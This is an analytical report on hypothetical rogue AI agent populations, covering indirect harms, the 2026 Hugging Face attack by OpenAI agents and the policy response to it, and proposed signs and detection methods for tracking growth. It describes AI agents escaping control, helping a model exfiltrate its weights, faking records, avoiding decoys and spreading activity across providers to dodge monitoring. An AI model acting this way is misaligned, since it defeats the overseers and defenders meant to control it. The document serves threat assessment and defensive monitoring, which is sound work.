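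Governments could supply agents with money and targets, then deny responsibility by blaming any attack on software that nobody controls. But the agents might attack something else, and most governments would probably prefer agents that obey. To help either kind of ally, a population would need to be capable but not necessarily large. Gulf News quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute as saying that an AI might have no clear motive to hack a hospital, while people seeking money or political advantage would have one.

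### Help for an AI inside a company

Safety researchers worry that a model running inside an AI company could secretly pursue goals its developers didn't intend. If such a model tried to copy its weights out of the company, it would need somewhere to put them and a way to pay for chips. A rogue population could already have servers and accounts that the model could use.

The agents would first have to contact the model without the company noticing, and then the model would have to get about a terabyte of data past the company's controls. Outside servers wouldn't help much with the transfer, since a company can monitor the total amount of data leaving its network. The transfer is the step least likely to succeed, unless the outside agents can also break in.

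The agents would also need a reason to help. Copies of the model being helped might share its goals, but agents running on a different, published model might not. In Ånestrand's scenario, some rogue agents try to free their "imprisoned cousins", but Ånestrand credits the later escape of Agent-4, a much more capable model, to its own careful planning.

A helper doesn't have to be large or especially capable. In the British government's tests, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. A forgotten server with a working password could provide some of the help that a rogue population would. Companies therefore have reason to look for abandoned accounts and servers whether or not they expect an outbreak.

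### Noise and mistaken blame

Constant attacks by rogue agents could hide a more serious one. Suppose a security team can investigate 50 alerts a day and normally gets 40. If rogue agents add 200 more that look the same, the team can investigate only about one in five, and a dangerous intrusion will probably go unexamined that day. Something similar happened at OpenAI in June, when staff assumed an alarm came from an approved hacking test.

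This effect requires a large population but not a capable one. It also requires that defenders can't tell the attacks apart, which is the most doubtful assumption. Agents running the same model with similar scaffolding would probably behave similarly, and defenders could use their own AI to sort routine attacks from unusual ones. Small organisations without such tools would suffer more.

Confusion about blame is more dangerous because it could start a war. Generous and colleagues point out that deterrence only works if attackers think they might get caught. Nobody could launch a nuclear missile anonymously, but a cyberattack or a slow-acting biological weapon may be much harder to trace. If people know that a rogue population exists, a government could attack and let the rogue AIs take the blame. Rogue agents could also shut down a power grid during a crisis, and the victim might mistakenly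 retaliate against a rival country. Generous and colleagues worry that AI could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual steps in between.

People can blame the wrong cause for a disruption even without a rogue population. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* describes outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. US homeland security secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed tech industry contact believed superintelligence could be responsible. He also said he was 98% certain that the outages weren't cyberattacks. Investigators and the companies pointed to causes such as a router installation, a software bug and insufficient network capacity, and none reported evidence of malicious AI.

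Even a small population would make such suspicions more believable, as long as people thought it capable of the attack. The weakest step in this scenario is from suspicion to retaliation, because governments have faced anonymous cyberattacks for decades and have usually responded cautiously. Caution is harder when an attack has killed people or leaders think they have only hours to decide.

### Weaker institutions

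A large rogue population could also weaken the organisations that deal with other dangers. Fraud and fake identities would take up the time of police, courts and banks, and people would trust official messages less. When a pandemic or a more dangerous AI arrived, those organisations would be slower to act and fewer people would listen to them.

In Ånestrand's scenario, cloud companies oppose identity checks because they profit from selling computing power to rogue agents, and some countries welcome the extra labour. By early 2027, several hundred thousand rogue AIs and a few million people support a movement for AI rights. A government that wanted to remove the agents would then face opposition from voters and businesses.

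In this scenario, the number of rogue AIs matters more than their ability. The weakest step in the argument is from irritating institutions to incapacitating them, because societies have lived with spam, scams and ransomware for years without losing the ability to govern. Harm to institutions is also the hardest effect to check, since an institution that responds badly to an emergency usually has several other problems that could explain the failure.

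### Compared with a direct takeover

A rogue population would have to be very large, and probably close to the frontier of AI capability, to seize power itself. Most of the indirect effects require only one of these, so they could happen sooner and with weaker agents. How much these effects matter depends on how dangerous the world would be without them.

To use invented numbers, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that governments seriously try to slow AI down, and that a successful slowdown would cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If a rogue population lowered the slowdown's chance of success from 50% to 40%, it would add 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, or one chance in 500. Someone who thought AI was otherwise fairly safe would put the benefit of a slowdown near zero, and so would put this added risk near zero too.

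Ngo's position gives some support to the indirect argument. He thinks that the models people deploy on purpose are much more dangerous than rogue ones. If so, a rogue population would do most of its harm by making those models harder to restrain. For agents weaker than frontier models, the indirect effects probably matter more than a direct takeover, and the most worrying are mistaken blame and stolen weights during a pause. Criminals, governments or anyone with a published model could cause most of the other indirect harms without help from a rogue population.

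A rogue population might even reduce other dangers. In Ånestrand's scenario, constant crises sustain political support for cooperation, and Agent-4's escape leads the United States and China to build a safer AI together and install secure hardware that denies rogue agents access to chips.

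## Whether an outbreak would alert people or be accepted as normal

The sceptic on LessWrong who expects rogue agents to stay weak also thinks they could make the world safer. In this view, agents that did real harm without threatening everyone would push people to work on safety sooner. They would also give defenders practice against clever non-human opponents, without speeding up the leading developers. The sceptic treats an outbreak as a warning shot and assumes that people do little useful work on a danger until it feels close.

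A commenter disagreed, arguing that a good warning shot has "maximal drama and minimal damage". By that standard, the attack on Hugging Face was close to ideal, because it looked like exactly what safety researchers had feared and hurt hardly anyone except OpenAI. A self-sustaining population would probably be the reverse, causing a steady stream of small harms that people learned to live with. Meanwhile, it might gain power and weaken the institutions that could stop it.

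### When disasters change policy

Political scientists call a disaster that forces an issue onto the political agenda a focusing event. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he examined changed which issues dominated debate in their field, and that organised groups often tried afterwards to widen the debate or contain it. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a potential focusing event has to be sudden and fairly rare, do harm or point to future harm, affect a particular place or community, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The attack on Hugging Face fits this description fairly well.

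Attention only sometimes leads to a law. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress ended years of deadlock over oil spills and passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. School shootings in the United States also draw enormous attention but rarely change policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on bitterly disputed issues, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to keep the others from being heard.

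They also report that a single event seldom leads to new policy. Officials more often act after several events have revealed the same problem, and only while the public and the press are still paying attention. Even a new law may only increase funding for existing programmes.

Slow crises don't fit the theory well. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 took up a lot of Congress's time, but the pandemic wasn't sudden or confined to one place, and by early 2021 it had led to little learning about future outbreaks. People usually come to recognise a disease as a problem while cases accumulate. If cases rise within months, as they did for Ebola in 2014, the effect can resemble that of a sudden disaster.

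A rogue population would probably become known in the same way. If it doubled every 37 days, it would grow about 900-fold in a year, and the count of infected machines would alarm people much as an epidemic does. If it levelled off at a few thousand agents, the statistics would be flat and few people would read them, so people are most likely to get used to a population that is only a nuisance. That would do little harm if the population stayed at its limit, but a better open-weight model could raise the limit after people had stopped watching.

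### How organisations get used to danger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation comes to accept a risk it once considered unacceptable. In January 1986, rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart after launch, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had known about problems with the seals for years. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they added heat-resistant putty, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning safely. Before the last launch, engineers who had repeatedly recommended flying with known flaws warned about the cold, but they didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers.

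Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Schedule pressure, poor communication and workplace culture gradually turn departures from safety rules into ordinary practice. Vaughan concluded that the accident came from mistakes rather than misconduct, although the official inquiry had suggested that managers knowingly broke rules to launch on time.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, staff attributed a security alarm to a hacking test. Such an alarm isn't surprising at a company that runs hacking tests all the time. The comparison is imperfect, because NASA's engineers understood the flaw they were accepting, while OpenAI's staff hadn't yet worked out what the agents were doing.

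A company that found rogue agents on its servers every few months could also come to accept them as normal. Each time it cleaned up successfully, paid the bill and carried on, the next intrusion would seem less important. It's less clear that a whole society would do this. Vaughan studied one organisation with its own rules and its own launch decisions. In a wider society, victims, journalists and opposition politicians would have reasons to keep complaining about rogue agents even if most companies had stopped caring.

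### Four conditions for a useful warning

Four conditions seem to matter in these cases, although none of the studies sets them out as a list. The Exxon Valdez spill had a visible victim (a coastline covered in oil) and a clear cause. Proposals were already waiting in Congress, and organised groups wanted them passed. This is how two kinds of AI incident compare:

| Condition | Attack on Hugging Face | Quiet population on stolen machines |
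|---|---|---|
| Visible victim | A well-known company that announced the break-in | Thousands of owners who each lose a little, and some who never notice |
| Clear cause | OpenAI admitted responsibility within days | Investigators might mistake the agents for ordinary criminals |
| Ready proposal | Audits and shutdown powers for AI companies | Cleaning privately owned machines in many countries |
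| Organised group that wants it | Safety researchers, some AI executives and members of both American parties | Perhaps security companies |

The dispute over whether OpenAI's negligence caused the attack on Hugging Face probably did little to weaken the attack's effect as a warning, since either answer could justify stricter rules for the company.

### What happened after the attack

The reaction in the United States can be dated fairly precisely:

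- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible, five days after Hugging Face had reported the break-in, according to IBTimes UK.
- 23 July: Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.
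- 12 September: Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Three days later, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, from opposite parties, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.
- 29 September: The White House announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them.
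- 15 October: The White House's AI task force had adopted its charter, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported.
- 3 November: Democrats won both houses of Congress. They take control in January.
- 3 December: The task force and six companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the accord's deadlines. The companies are to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, a direct response to the summer's incidents. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*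 (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", so a company that misses a deadline would not be breaking the law.

President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Companies could still choose to slow down, as Amodei says Anthropic did with its next model. A delay costs a company money, so it is better evidence of alarm than a statement, although the company can end it at any time.

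Congress had passed none of the main AI bills by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law, so the strongest restraint on companies may already be an informal practice that the next president could drop.

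They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. Most of its rules would take effect only after 18 months, so they would start in mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

Five months without a law isn't strong evidence that the warning failed. The Oil Pollution Act came about 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, and the same delay here would last until December 2027. The new majority also seems to want a law. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, a spokeswoman for the Democrats' Senate leader promises comprehensive legislation, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk. But Trump could veto a bill, and in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm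 Crowell & Moring calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Other AI controversies compete for the same attention. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive in a series of hearings, partly about whether the company's chips had reached China illegally. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists both chip exports and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats and outside groups want investigated next year.

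The clearest binding results so far concern data centres. Crowell & Moring report that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them in November. Data centres fit the four conditions well, because neighbours can hear them, everyone can identify their owners, the proposal is simple, and local residents already have a reason to organise. Rogue agents may cause more harm in the long run, but so far there has been much less about them for voters to decide.

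### What the polls can show

Only one of three September polls shows a trend. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 20 September. In that survey, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the series began in March. The survey had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points, so the increase since August could easily be due to chance.

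The poll also came after Amodei's essay and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI could wipe out humanity. In addition, 69% of respondents said they had followed news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. So even if opinion did change, the attack on Hugging Face might not have been the main reason.

The other polls measure opinion only after the summer:

- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of adults said so in late September, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.
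- Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) adds that about eight in ten thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, and that even more worried about people using it to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether.

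Because the parties agree on human control of AI, the issue looks more like oil spills than school shootings. They disagree more about how important it is to compete with China, which is the president's reason for refusing to slow AI development.

The elections provide weaker evidence. One exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but that figure doesn't separate voters afraid of rogue agents from those angry about electricity prices.

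### The outages of November

The outages that prompted November's speculation about superintelligence began on 12 November and by 17 November had also hit Apple, Marriott and an internal network of the National Security Agency. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) reports that the failure at the Federal Aviation Administration alone stopped flights for nearly five hours and led to more than 18,000 cancellations.

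On 16 November, Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, passed on an unnamed contact's speculation that AI had probably caused a recent spate of outages, but he offered no technical evidence. The contact's theory was that programs which write and repair their own code were setting off chains of failures in older systems. It did not involve rogue agents. The second-hand guess quickly became a headline in Hindustan Times, *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026).

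Better-founded warnings came out at the same time. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reports that on 13 November, the day the flights stopped, the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers were using ARTEX, an open-source system of AI agents, to automate attacks on banks, hospitals, governments and others. Google published its warning about autonomous attacks on the day Mullin spoke. Both warnings described programs that people had observed, but the outages affected far more people and were easier to show on television.

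Officials may also have lost some trust by reassuring people. President Trump said "It's fine", but four days after the flights stopped, the transportation secretary admitted that the root cause was still unclear. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, asked how companies could rule out a cyberattack if they didn't know what had happened. Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI did play a part, because it finds flaws so quickly that companies have to repair many fragile systems at once. If he's right, AI can cause widespread disruption without any agent being out of control, which would make a real outbreak harder to recognise.

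False alarms could make people ignore the next warning, but nobody seems to have measured whether this one did. It may also have been useful practice. Some Republican lawmakers demanded briefings, and more than two dozen House members formed a group that month that plans to help assess the causes of future AI incidents. If such a group could quickly rule out AI when it isn't the cause, people would be more likely to believe later warnings.

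### When there is no company to blame

Most of the measures that followed the summer's incidents apply to AI companies, and OpenAI was an obvious target. Governments could question it, and the Los Angeles Times reports that California accused it of having "misled and endangered the public" by testing models without safeguards. If a rogue population were running on a published model, governments would have no such obvious target. The model's developer might be abroad and might have done nothing illegal, the owners of the machines would be victims, and whoever released the agents might never be found. In October, unidentified hackers took control of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling food and starting fires. AI may not have been involved, but the case shows that an attack can harm many people without leaving governments anyone to question.

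The Kill Switch Act would not cover rogue agents running on a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers a system only if training it costs more than $100 million in computing and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At recent chip rents, training DeepSeek-R1 would cost roughly $8 million to $12 million. A shutdown order wouldn't work on these agents anyway, because nobody could carry it out.

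As written, the bill wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face either, though that kind of incident brought it attention. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and leaves out incidents inside structured testing, but the attack involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released and began in a test. The bill was still in committee in late November, so Congress could change this.

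A disaster can change policy even when nobody is to blame. Birkland counted natural disasters, such as earthquakes and hurricanes, among the events that can reshape debate. Governments respond to them with building codes, emergency services and aid, which make everyone less vulnerable. For rogue agents, the equivalent would be faster software repairs, help for hospitals and small utilities, and identity checks on people who rent chips. These measures would affect far more organisations than a rule for six AI companies, so more would object, and each would gain little from complying if the others didn't.

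The reaction to the 2026 incidents moderately supports the warning-shot hypothesis. Five months after the attack on Hugging Face, AI was still a major political concern, and general demands for action had turned into detailed bills and promises with deadlines. But the AI companies' own warnings and the spread of data centres explain part of that, and the promises can't be enforced. The evidence also comes from a sudden attack by an identified company's agents. For a quiet population with no owner, the research on slow crises and the lack of a ready proposal make it more likely that people would adjust to the harm, at least until the agents did something as dramatic as that attack.

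## Signs that would show a growing threat

If people are likely to get used to a quiet rogue population, somebody should decide in advance which observations would show that it was no longer just a nuisance. Otherwise, governments would face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act before the evidence is clear, they may be stuck with measures that don't work, and if they wait, the harm may come first. Agreeing on those observations early makes the dilemma less severe.

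### What makes a good signpost

A good signpost is something people can observe, whose meaning they decided in advance, and which is more likely under one outcome than the other. Much alarming news fails the last condition. Outages like those of November happen whether a rogue population is growing, stable or absent, and attacks by criminals' AI agents could become more common under either outcome.

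Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a rogue AI population will keep growing, then sees a sign that is four times as likely if the population will keep growing as if it will stay bounded. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a chance of about 31%. A second sign of the same strength would raise the chance to 64%, but only if the two signs were independent. Many aren't, since a population with more money can also rent more chips and hire more people.

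The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale for use before a crisis. At Level 0, nobody has observed any sign that AI is escaping control. At Level 1, signs appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed the summer's incidents at Level 2. The levels measure how far bad behaviour has spread beyond the laboratory. A bounded population and a growing one would both pass through Level 2, so the scale can't distinguish them at that point.

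### Nine signs to track

The readings below are proposals, which people with better data should adjust before an outbreak. "Not measured" means no figure is known for a rogue population, mainly because full escape is still hypothetical, as Sourbut (2026) notes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*.

| Sign | Suggests a nuisance | Suggests growth | Who could measure it | Latest known value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
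| Number of active agents | Flat, or growing more slowly each month | Triples in six months, after allowing for better detection | Security companies, cloud providers | Not measured |
| Recovery after a takedown | Returns to its old size at most | Passes its old size within three months | Police, security companies | Not measured; agents at OpenAI rebuilt an erased message board within two days |
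| Share of computing power paid for or stolen | Mostly stolen, on scattered machines | Mostly rented, in large clusters | Cloud providers | Not measured |
| Lag behind frontier models | Uses only models that anyone can download | Runs a better model than any published one | AI developers, government testers | Not measured for a population; published models trail by about four months, and up to seven on hacking |
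| Defenders' loss rate | Rises as the population grows | Stays level or falls as the population grows | Network operators, security companies | Not measured; companies take a median of 10 days to notice an intruder |
| Money held beyond running costs | Less than three months' costs | More than a year's costs, and rising | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges | Not measured |
| Human or state partners | People hired for single jobs | A government that refuses to shut down the agents' servers | Police, intelligence agencies | Not measured |
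| Coordination across groups | Groups ignore or compete with each other | Groups share money, chips or stolen access | Security companies, AI developers | Not measured; about 1,200 agents shared a message board inside OpenAI |
| Physical-world activity | Occasional purchases and errands | Control of buildings, power supplies or laboratories | Police, suppliers, landlords | Not measured |

How far a rogue population's models lag behind the frontier could be some of the strongest evidence of whether the threat is growing. A population that held a better model than any published one must have stolen or trained it, and neither would be easy for a group that was barely surviving. Investigators could identify the model from its behavior, but they would also have to rule out that the population was only accessing it through a stolen API key. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) studies how to work out which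 models and scaffolding are behind an attack.

A takedown is the closest defenders can get to an experiment on whether something limits the population's growth. If they remove half the agents and the population returns to its old size and stops growing, something is limiting it. If it grows past its old size, the limit has risen or never existed. A population that depends on cooperation might instead fall below the minimum size it needs to sustain itself and die out, which would help defenders plan the next takedown.

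The split between rented and stolen chips is a weaker sign of a growing threat. Stolen access tends to end quickly, but a population of agents that is good enough at stealing could still grow. A shift towards rented chips matters mainly because it would mean the agents had an income and could pass as ordinary customers.

Support from a government or activity in the physical world would be strong evidence of a growing threat, but both would probably appear late. Rebels with a willing foreign host have won far more often than others, so even a few rogue agents would be alarming if a government protected them. By the time agents controlled a power supply, though, there would be little time left to act. The agents' savings and their ability to recover after takedowns should change sooner.

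### What outsiders can see

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked how well investigators could detect escaped AI from public information, such as internet records, company filings and user posts. They interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 traces that an uncontrolled system might leave, rating how easy each is to monitor and how much it would reveal.

Conversations that users post online in which an AI ignores or manipulates them, and odd output such as far more work than the task needed, got the highest ratings for both how much they reveal and how easy they are to monitor. Signs that a system is copying itself across the internet are the most relevant to growth and would reveal just as much. But they are hard to monitor without legal powers to see companies' data, so they are largely out of reach for journalists and independent researchers.

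The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, already collects users' conversations with AI systems. It found 698 cases of apparent scheming in more than 183,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. Monthly cases rose 4.9-fold over that period, while posts discussing such behaviour rose 1.7-fold, so extra attention explains only part of the rise. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents for July, nearly twice June's figure. But these cases come from people describing AI systems they were using. A rogue population would have no users to report it, and its victims may not realise that an AI was involved.

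Bollinger and colleagues also recommend watching the companies that run frontier models. An agent that depends on one of these models must send every step of its reasoning to one of a few providers. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring that traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But ordinary software sends the same kind of traffic, so a large volume alone does not prove that a rogue agent is present.

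A population running open-weight models on its own machines would avoid these providers completely. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that such an agent leaves almost no traces for outsiders to find. Outsiders would have to look for strange behaviour on the network instead, and a security engineer said of years of attempts to automate this, "we never really succeeded at that". Several interviewees thought that models on consumer hardware were too weak to matter, but this is only partly reassuring, since a small model copied itself in some of Palisade's tests.

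### Decoys

A decoy is a fake server or account that a defender puts online to attract attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so almost every contact with it is suspicious, whereas as many as 99% of the alarms in an ordinary security centre can be false (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026).

Palisade runs a decoy built to tell AI agents from other visitors. The text it displays contains hidden instructions that a person would be unlikely to follow and a conventional program couldn't understand. The decoy also times replies, because an agent answers much faster than a person can type. By early 2026 it had recorded over 21 million connection attempts, 14 of them possibly from AI agents, and confirmed three with both tests.

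There may have been fewer than 14 possible AI agents, because Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a public page with figures from December 2025, traces the 14 attempts to only seven internet addresses. By then the decoy had recorded 16.6 million attempts, over four million more than at the earlier count, but still only 14 possible and three confirmed agents. This is decent evidence that AI agents seldom attacked random machines at that time, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that the decoy received a narrow slice of the world's attacks and could detect only fully autonomous agents.

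Decoys can also capture a program's instructions, which a count of visitors would miss. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the instructions Symantec's decoy captured included about 74 tools and told the program to reinfect systems it had already compromised. Reinfection bears directly on how well a population might recover after a takedown.

Counts from different decoys are much harder to use. Techzine reports 35,000 attack sessions at decoys run by Pillar Security between December 2025 and January 2026. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* reports more than 91,000 sessions at GreyNoise's decoys between October and January. Symantec counted 127,000 requests by October 2026, and Zenity Labs counted three separate operators using its decoys to run hacking tools between March and May. Plotting the first and third figures together would show a meaningless rise,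 because one agent can open thousands of sessions and each company watched different machines. To measure a trend, a company would have to keep the same decoys in place for years and count the same thing throughout.

A quiet population might never touch a decoy, because it could rent its machines or pick its targets instead of scanning the internet at random. *Say Shibboleth* also describes attacking agents that recognise and avoid decoys, and newer models are better at resisting hidden instructions. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest decoys that offer poorly protected computing power, which is sensible bait because a growing population has to look for more of it.

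### Records held by cloud and payment companies

Companies that rent out chips or move money hold the most useful records, but each agent may look like an ordinary customer. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could write five million tokens a day for about $75, or roughly $27,000 a year. A thousand agents with separate accounts would therefore look like a thousand small businesses. To connect them, a provider would need shared details, such as the same source of money or similar domain names.

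AI developers already publish some of their findings on misuse. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, sorted a year of Anthropic's misuse investigations by attack technique and shared some of the results with Verizon for its annual data breach report. Cloud and payment companies could publish similar figures on accounts that seemed to be controlled by software with no owner. How long each account stayed open would help estimate the loss rate, and its balance at closing would show how much money the agents held.

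A population could hide from these companies by spreading its spending across many of them, by setting up front companies, or by using hijacked household devices, which produce no cloud bill. Relying on hijacked devices would greatly limit what the population could do, because even millions of them add up to very little computing power. Spreading out its spending would limit it much less. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that attackers already divide the steps of an attack among several models and companies, so no single company sees enough to recognize the attack. They propose an international exchange where AI developers and cloud companies would pool their warnings. An interviewee in the study by Bollinger and colleagues thought voluntary sharing "deeply unlikely" and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get companies to share.

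Pooled lists would also help estimate how many agents nobody has found, by a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose cloud companies identify 300 agents, payment companies identify 200, and 60 agents are on both lists. The cloud companies found 60 of the payment companies' 200, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all agents, the population is about 1,000, and 560 agents are on neither list. The estimate would be too low if agents that avoid one list tend to avoid the other, as agents that are good at hiding probably would.

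### A worked example

Imagine that monthly counts of detected agents are 500, 700 and 980. Each count is 1.4 times the one before, so the number is growing by 40% a month and doubles about every two months. If that continued for a year, it would multiply by

1.4^12 ≈ 56.7,

and the 980 agents would become about 55,600. If each needed two H100 chips, the population would pass METR's reported danger level of 10,000 chips in about five months.

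Three monthly counts are too few to show that growth will continue at the same rate. Suppose the population is limited to 5,000 agents and its growth rate falls steadily as it nears that limit. If it rose from 500 to 700 in one month, it would reach about 968 the next month, compared with 980 if it had kept growing by 40% a month. Counting errors would easily hide that difference. By the sixth count the gap would be clear, at about 2,250 agents instead of 2,690.

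The counts could also rise while the population stayed the same size. If there were 2,000 agents the whole time, and defenders found 25% of them in the first month, 35% in the second and 49% in the third, they would report the same 500, 700 and 980. Better detection could explain a rise of 40% a month for only two more months, because defenders can't find more than 100% of the agents. If there were 20,000 agents, it could explain the rise for another eight months.

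The loss rate would settle the matter, if investigators also knew how long each agent had been running. Suppose a fifth of the agents disappear every month. A stable population replaces that fifth, so about 196 of the 980 detected agents should be less than a month old. In a population that is really growing by 40%, 560 of the previous month's 700 agents would remain and 420 would be new. In general,

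monthly growth factor = (1 − loss rate) ÷ (1 − share of agents less than a month old),

which gives 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1 for the stable population and 0.8 ÷ 0.571 = 1.4 for the growing one. The result doesn't depend on what share of the agents defenders find, as long as they find old and new ones equally easily. If better detection were behind the rise, many of the newly found agents would turn out to have been running for months.

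Both measurements are possible but difficult. Installation dates on a captured machine could be false, since agents in the Hugging Face attack faked some of their records, so investigators would have to check them against the network provider's logs. To measure the loss rate, defenders would have to leave a small random sample of agents running and count how many disappeared, although those agents could do harm in the meantime. If newer agents hid better than older ones, the sample would contain too few of them and the formula would understate growth.
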